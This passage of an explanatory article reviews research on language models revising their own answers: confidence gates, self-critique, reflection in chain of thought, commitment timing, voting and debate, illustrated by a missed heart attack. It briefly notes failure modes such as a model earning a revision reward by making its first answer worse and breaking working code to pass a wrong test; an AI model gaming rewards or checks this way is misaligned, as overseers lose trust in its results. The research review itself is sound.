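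| Llama 3.1 8B, school maths | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, causal reasoning | 66.6% | 77.8% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, causal reasoning | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

In the first row, the gate let through useful revisions and blocked enough harmful ones to turn a loss of 8.5 points into a gain of 5.2. In the last row, it eliminated a gain of 27.6 points. Gating is difficult partly because identifying a doubtful answer doesn't show whether revising it would help. A model may be unsure because it doesn't know the answer, in which case a second attempt will be no better than the first. Zhang treats the gains as exploratory because he could not confirm for every gate that the questions used to build it were separate from those used to test it. A gate also requires questions with known answers.

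In *MarkovScale*, the gate skips rethinking when the predicted accuracy of the first answer to a question is already above *r*/(*r* + *h*). The full system was more accurate than plain rethinking, scoring 95.0% against 91.2% on competition maths with a 7-billion-parameter model. But it also had a stopping rule and a separate model that scored the answers. When Wang and colleagues removed only the gate, accuracy did not change on any of the five tests, so this experiment provides little evidence that the gate itself improved accuracy.

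A gate based on confidence can miss premature closure because it reopens only answers with low confidence, and a model that has closed too early may be highly confident. In the example above, the gate would never reopen the four confident mistakes. If the assistant gave reflux a probability of 0.95, the gate would leave that diagnosis in place. Measuring confidence before the model sees its own answer should help a little, because seeing the answer can inflate the figure. A safer design would also reopen the diagnosis whenever an important new fact arrives, such as the troponin result, regardless of confidence.

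The break-even rule gives every mistake equal weight, but a doctor would not. Suppose that 95% of an assistant's reflux diagnoses are right and the rest are missed heart attacks, each 20 times as harmful as a needless trip to hospital. Correcting one missed heart attack then makes up for 20 false alarms, and the required ratio of *r* to *h* falls from 19 to 0.95. A second look at every reflux diagnosis could therefore be worthwhile, even though it might make the assistant wrong more often.

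## Self-critique

In self-critique, a model writes a review of its own answer and can then revise it. The review has to describe what is right or wrong with the answer, which a reply to "Are you sure?" does not.

Suppose the model has told the man with chest pain that he has reflux, and a program sends the reply back to it for criticism. The model first has to detect that something is wrong, then locate the fault: reflux doesn't explain the sweating. Next, it has to repair the answer by considering a heart problem and withdrawing the antacid plan. Finally, it has to know when to stop, because another round of criticism might lead it to dismiss the sweating as anxiety.

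A failure at any step can spoil the result. Suppose a model detects 40% of its wrong answers and repairs half of those, so that it corrects 20% of its wrong answers. If it also finds fault with 10% of its right answers and changes half of those to wrong ones, it loses 5% of its right answers. By the break-even rule for a second look, self-critique then helps only if fewer than 80% of the model's first answers are right.

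### Early results and the answer key

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) popularized a loop in which the model answers, writes feedback on its answer, and uses the feedback to rewrite it. The model repeats this up to four times, stopping earlier if the feedback indicates that the answer is good enough. The feedback is supposed to be specific, such as pointing out that a program adds up numbers one by one when a formula would do. Every earlier answer, including the first, stays in the prompt as the model revises.

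The method worked well for writing. When GPT-4 revised its replies in a dialogue task, its preference score rose from 25.4% to 74.6%. On school maths, however, its accuracy rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. Madaan and colleagues attribute the small gain in maths to models failing to detect their own errors. ChatGPT responded "everything looks good" to 94% of its maths answers, although about a quarter of them were wrong. Even if every complaint was justified, it caught less than a quarter of its mistakes.

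*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) adds an evaluator that scores each attempt. If the attempt failed, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong, keeps it in memory and tries again. The system solved 91% of a set of Python problems, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone. It also improved on questions about Wikipedia articles, but there the evaluator compared each answer with the correct one, so the model retried only wrong answers and never had the chance to change a right one.

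Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested how much such help matters. They asked models to criticise and revise their answers for up to two rounds. In one version, an answer key stopped the process as soon as the answer was right. In the other, the models had to decide for themselves:

| Model and test | First answer | After two rounds, no answer key | With the answer key |
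|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Without the answer key, accuracy fell in every row. The gains with the key are weak evidence that the critiques helped. The common-sense questions have five options, so guessing at random among the remaining ones whenever the key showed an answer was wrong would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to about 88% in two rounds.

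Huang and colleagues also found a flaw in one of the writing results. In a task where the model had to use a given list of words, the feedback prompt contained fuller instructions than the first prompt. When they put those instructions in the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8%, and self-critique lowered this to 75.1%.

Since 2023, newer models have begun to gain from self-critique on some tasks, mainly those where an answer is easy to check. Many models also now review their work inside the chain of thought.

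### Reviewing an answer inside the chain of thought

A reasoning model often reaches an answer, writes something like "let me double-check", and continues for many more lines. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of this extra text. The researchers collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of maths problems. Another model marked every line that stated a possible final answer, and people who checked a sample of these marks agreed with 94% of them. The researchers call the text between one stated answer and the next a reflection.

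Over 90% of reflections kept the first answer or restated it in another correct form. For most models, fewer than 2% of reflections changed a wrong answer to a right one. The text after the first stated answer took up 17% to 48% of all tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

These figures somewhat understate how useful reflection is. The 90% counts reflections rather than problems, so a model that states a right answer six times adds five confirmations. In a separate test, Kang and colleagues used a small detector to stop Qwen3-8B at its first stated answer. Accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, so the later text had removed about a fifth of the errors. They also don't count corrections made before the first stated answer as reflection, even when a model notices a slip in its algebra and fixes it on the next line.

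The models also reviewed their work at the wrong times. They stated an answer earlier and reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where a review seems more likely to find a mistake.

The researchers then trained two small models on solutions that contained between one and six stated answers, keeping the total amount of training text the same. Accuracy was about 4 points higher with six answers than with one, but 3.75 points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections. The chance that a model's next answer would fix a wrong one stayed at roughly 4% to 6%, whether examples that corrected a mistake made up none or all of the training set.

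This seems to conflict with Tsui's finding that training on reasoning examples greatly reduced the self-correction blind spot, but the two studies tested different kinds of errors. Tsui inserted errors, many of them obvious, into the model's reply, while Kang and colleagues studied mistakes the models had made on hard problems. A model may learn to check its work and still be unable to find its own subtler mistakes.

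### Finding the point of commitment

A model may favour an answer long before writing it down. To find out when, Datta and colleagues interrupted the reasoning after every sentence by inserting the marker that ends the reasoning stage. If the model answers C at every interruption from the third sentence onwards, the rest of the reasoning did not change its answer.

The predicted answer often switched to another option for a sentence or two and then switched back, so the researchers counted only changes that lasted for several sentences. Qwen3-4B changed its answer on 32% of questions overall, but the rate was about 77% for maths problems with numerical answers, 33% for multiple-choice questions and 1% for questions about which software tool to use.

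Together with the results of Kang and colleagues, this suggests that in maths, reasoning before the model first states an answer often changes what that answer will be, but reviewing the answer afterwards seldom changes it.

Forcing an answer has a weakness when the model always picks its most likely next word. If an experimenter only lets such a model carry on from the interruption, it will reproduce the same text and reach the same answer, which proves nothing about early commitment. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, avoid this by scoring the possible answers. At each token, they calculate

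δ = ln P(yes) − ln P(no),

where P is the probability that the model would continue with that answer. They treat the model as committed once δ favours its eventual answer by at least 2, which corresponds to 88% confidence, and never switches back before the answer appears.

Researchers asked Qwen3-4B simple questions, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and told it to give its verdict on the last of five lines. On average, it committed to an answer 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict. In the hardest version, it got 84% of the questions right. The measure of commitment tracked its eventual answer even when that answer was wrong, so the model can commit early to a wrong answer. However, the tasks were very short, and the researchers can identify when the model committed only afterwards, once they know it didn't switch back.

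### Is an early answer just an easy one?

Early commitment may only mean that the question was easy. A competent model will reach the right answer to an easy question at once and keep it, and the rest of its reasoning just explains the answer to the reader. The tool-choice questions fit this explanation, as does Datta and colleagues' finding that they could stop the reasoning early with little loss of accuracy.

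One way to find harmful cases is to look only at wrong answers. Pan, Xu and Shen (2026) did this with multiple-choice questions about images in *The Image Still Has a Say*. They scored the options at the start of the reasoning and after each quarter of it. In 33.8% of its errors, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had settled on the wrong option by the halfway point. The correct option was slightly ahead on average at the start, but the wrong one led after a quarter of the reasoning and stayed ahead.

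The researchers then replaced the image with a blank, blurred or unrelated one. The correct option's score fell more than the wrong one's, so the original image still supported the right answer even though the written reasoning had moved away from it. They also made the model give more weight to the relevant parts of the image when it wrote its final answer, leaving the reasoning unchanged. This corrected 7% to 18% of the wrong answers, depending on the test, and made 1% to 3% of the right ones wrong. The model could recover in these cases because the evidence was still in its input.

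Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, looked for harm in the reasoning itself. They interrupted two 32-billion-parameter models at eleven evenly spaced points in their reasoning and had each model answer several times at each point. A model's confidence at a given point is the share of these answers that match its final one. They then used a rank correlation to measure how consistently confidence rose during the reasoning, where 1 means a consistent rise and about 0 means no trend. They call confidence premature if the correlation is below 0.4.

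Another model, o3-mini, checked each statement in the reasoning for flaws such as ignored evidence or a conclusion that contradicts the argument. The table shows the average number of flaws per answer:

| Test | Premature confidence | Gradual confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Graduate-level science | 2.78 | 2.50 |
| Legal reasoning | 5.84 | 4.36 |
| Multi-step stories | 1.14 | 1.05 |

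Gai and colleagues write that premature confidence "strongly predicts" flawed reasoning, but the link is strong only for common-sense reasoning. On two of the four tests, the difference is about a tenth.

When the researchers looked only at correct answers to the common-sense questions, using a slightly higher cut-off, they found flawed reasoning in 12.5% of the prematurely confident answers and 3.7% of the others. If early confidence were only a sign of an easy question, we would expect fewer flaws in the prematurely confident answers, so this result counts against that explanation. It doesn't rule that explanation out, because a model that already knows an answer may write a careless justification without affecting the answer.

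The measure is also imprecise. A model that is sure from the start gets a low correlation, but so does one whose confidence fluctuates without a trend, as could happen on a confusing question. Gai and colleagues also found that premature confidence was more common in larger models before any reinforcement learning. Larger models know more answers in advance, which could explain that finding too.

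### Rewarding confidence that grows

Gai and colleagues turned their measure into a training reward. They keep the usual reward for a right final answer but also interrupt each attempt at six points. At each point *k*, they record *c*ₖ, the share of forced answers that are correct, and then subtract a penalty proportional to

0.5*c*₁ + 0.3*c*₂ + 0.1*c*₃ − 0.1*c*₄ − 0.3*c*₅ − 0.5*c*₆.

If the share rises from 0.1 through 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 to 1.0, the sum is −0.65. Subtracting this negative sum adds a bonus, so the model is more likely to reason this way again. If the share stays at 0.9, the weights cancel and the sum is zero. An attempt that is right from the start therefore gets the usual reward without the bonus.

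The method uses the correct final answers, as ordinary reinforcement learning on these problems does, although the paper's abstract describes it as needing no external labels. It doesn't need anyone to label the individual reasoning steps.

The largest gain was on a hard number puzzle, in which a model must combine four numbers to reach a target. A 3-billion-parameter model solved 19.1% of the puzzles after ordinary training and 61.1% with the new reward. On an easier version, accuracy rose only from 79.2% to 81.4%. On the hard puzzle, the share of answers with flawed reasoning fell from 93.5% to 45.5%.

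However, part of the gain came because the reward also credits failed attempts that pass through the right answer. When the researchers applied the reward only to successful attempts, the improvement on the hard puzzle was 24 points instead of 42.

Gains elsewhere were smaller. On science questions, three models improved by 3 to 6 points. On a set of hard maths problems, a model with 7 billion parameters went from 32.2% to 35.1%. On the 30 problems from a 2025 maths competition, the number that a smaller model solved at least once in 64 attempts rose only from 11 to 13 (36.7% to 43.3%).

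A model can earn the bonus by being unsure at the start, even on an easy question, so the reward may encourage needless doubt. Most of the experiments used hard problems, where early doubt is usually reasonable. Nobody has tested whether a model trained with this reward would hesitate over a clear emergency.

Reinforcement learning can also train revision directly, as Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues proposed in 2024 in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. Rewarding only the final answer doesn't seem to be enough. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after ordinary reinforcement learning and found that first answers improved by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while the contribution of later reflections grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. Rewarding improvement from the first answer to the second would address this, but a model could also earn that reward by making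 its first answer worse.

Rewarding gradual confidence is meant to prevent premature closure, while rewarding successful revision is meant to reopen an answer the model has already given. Gai and colleagues did not compare the two kinds of training on the same model.

### Critique or another attempt?

A critique takes time and computing power that the model could instead spend on answering the question again. In majority voting, also called self-consistency, a model answers the same question several times in separate runs, and a program picks the most common answer. The model cannot see answers from earlier runs, so it cannot repeat one just because it has seen it.

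Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, compared self-critique with voting at equal cost. The study used three Qwen2.5 models and 150 questions from each of two maths tests, and it counted every token the models wrote, including critiques. Self-Refine had three rounds of criticism:

| Model and test | One answer | Self-Refine | Voting at the same cost as Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, school maths | 72.0% | 72.0% | 78.3% |
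| 1.5B, competition maths | 47.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| 3B, school maths | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.1% |
| 3B, competition maths | 61.3% | 58.7% | 63.7% |
| 7B, school maths | 88.7% | 88.7% | 92.3% |
| 7B, competition maths | 66.7% | 66.7% | 73.0% |

In five of the six rows, three rounds of criticism did not change accuracy and used roughly five to six times as much compute as a single answer. None of the seven methods in the study reliably beat voting.

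Self-critique can also fail without anyone noticing. Reflexion retries only if the model judges its answer wrong, and the smallest model judged all 300 of its answers correct, so it never retried. When Mirzaei forced the models to reflect and retry anyway, voting did better on every test.

In another comparison, Mirzaei had each model write eight answers and then either choose the best one or let a program pick the most common. Both methods used the same eight answers. Counting beat the model's own choice by 5 to 17 points in the two smaller models, but by only 1 to 2 points in the 7B model, a gap that could be due to chance. Judgment may therefore improve with model size, and Mirzaei cites other researchers who found that a 7B model trained to check answers does better than counting.

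These are small models without a separate reasoning stage, and the study used only one prompt for each method. Voting works when the answer is a number or a letter, but a program can't easily identify the most common treatment plan. Voting also fails when the model makes the same mistake in most runs, such as mistaking burning pain after dinner for reflux.

### Debate

In a debate, several models or copies of one model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. This might help with the blind spot, because each one reads reasoning it didn't write. Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that debate among copies of GPT-3.5, using nine responses, raised accuracy on school maths from 76.7% to 83.0%, but voting over nine separate responses reached 88.2%.

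Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, repeated the comparison with 23 models that have downloadable weights. In each debate, three copies wrote three rounds of answers, and the control was a vote over nine separate answers:

| Test | One answer | Debate | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School maths | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic subjects | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
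| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate clearly beat a single answer on the last three tests, but it did not clearly beat voting on any of them. The copies wrote about as much text in debate as in voting, but in debate they also read each other's answers, so the total text read and written was 3.4 times as high. Helpful revisions outnumbered harmful ones in the debates, and nearly all of the benefit came from the first exchange of answers.

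Different models are less likely to share mistakes, and mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong initial majorities, compared with 42.9% for copies of one model. But the mixed teams still scored about 1 point lower than a vote among their own members.

Agreement in a debate can also be a form of premature closure. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, putting ten copies of one model into each debate. In the worst case, copies adopted the most common answer among their peers 85.5% of the time. Some groups produced a right answer and then voted for a wrong one. Debate was no more accurate than having each copy revise its own answer alone, and it used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens.

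Other comparisons are slightly more favorable to debate. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate did slightly better than voting on average, though many of its gains and losses cancelled out. In *Think More or Read More?* (2026), voting did at least as well as debate when both generated the same amount of text, but debate still beat a single model that reasoned at length. So if a developer has the compute to generate several answers, it makes sense to try voting first.

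### Checks that bring in new information

A critique, a vote and a debate among copies all rely on information the model already has. Running a program against tests adds new information about what the code does. This was true even in Reflexion, where the model wrote the tests itself, because the results came from running the program. A failed test shows that something is wrong and often roughly where, and passing all the tests gives the model a reason to stop. If a test is wrong, however, the model may break a working program to pass it.

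Retrieved documents can also supply facts the model lacks. Reflexion included a version that searched Wikipedia, but that version used the answer key to decide when to try again, so the experiment doesn't show how well retrieved evidence would work without an answer key.

A second model may have information that the first lacks, but if it is given only the same transcript, it can't determine the man's troponin level.

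### Why ease of checking matters

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested self-critique on five newer models without outside help. One task, SAT, is a logic puzzle in which the model must set variables to true or false so that every condition holds. Finding a solution to a large puzzle is hard, but checking one is simple. For example, if the conditions are "A or B" and "not A, or C", and the model sets A to true and C to false, it can check each condition and see that the second one fails.

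They also used Humanity's Last Exam, whose specialist questions may take as much expertise to check as to answer. The shares below follow from the published percentages:

| Model | SAT: wrong answers corrected | SAT: right answers spoiled | Exam: wrong answers corrected | Exam: right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% | 6% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | 12% | 77% |
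| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | under 1% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% | under 1% | 19% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro | 100% | 0% | 16% | 27% |

The models corrected at least half of their mistakes on the logic puzzles and abandoned almost none of their right answers. On the exam, four of the five models abandoned more than half of their right answers. Accuracy on the exam still rose by 1 to 7 points for every model, because they had few right answers to lose. Some of this gain may come from lucky guesses, since the questions were multiple choice and four of the models began with less than 17% right.

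The same pattern appeared within another collection of reasoning tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rated how easily a model could check its answers to each kind of task, and self-critique tended to help more on tasks with higher ratings (rank correlation 0.65). It also tended to help more on tasks that required more reasoning (correlation 0.54).

When there is no clear standard of correctness, a model may revise for the sake of revising. In a word game where players give one-word clues, Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed its first clue and replaced it in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

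An easy check helps at every step of the loop. In the logic puzzle, a failed condition reveals the error and shows which variables to look at. The model can stop once every condition holds, and it has little reason to change right answers because they pass the check. But Stav and colleagues did not compare self-critique with other uses of the same computing power. With this check, a program could also generate new solutions until one passed.

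The assistant can only partly check a diagnosis by rereading the transcript. It can ask whether reflux explains each symptom, and should then notice that reflux doesn't explain the sweating, but it can't confirm that the man's heart is healthy. In a good critique, it would therefore tell him to seek urgent care and get a troponin test, rather than replace one confident diagnosis with another.
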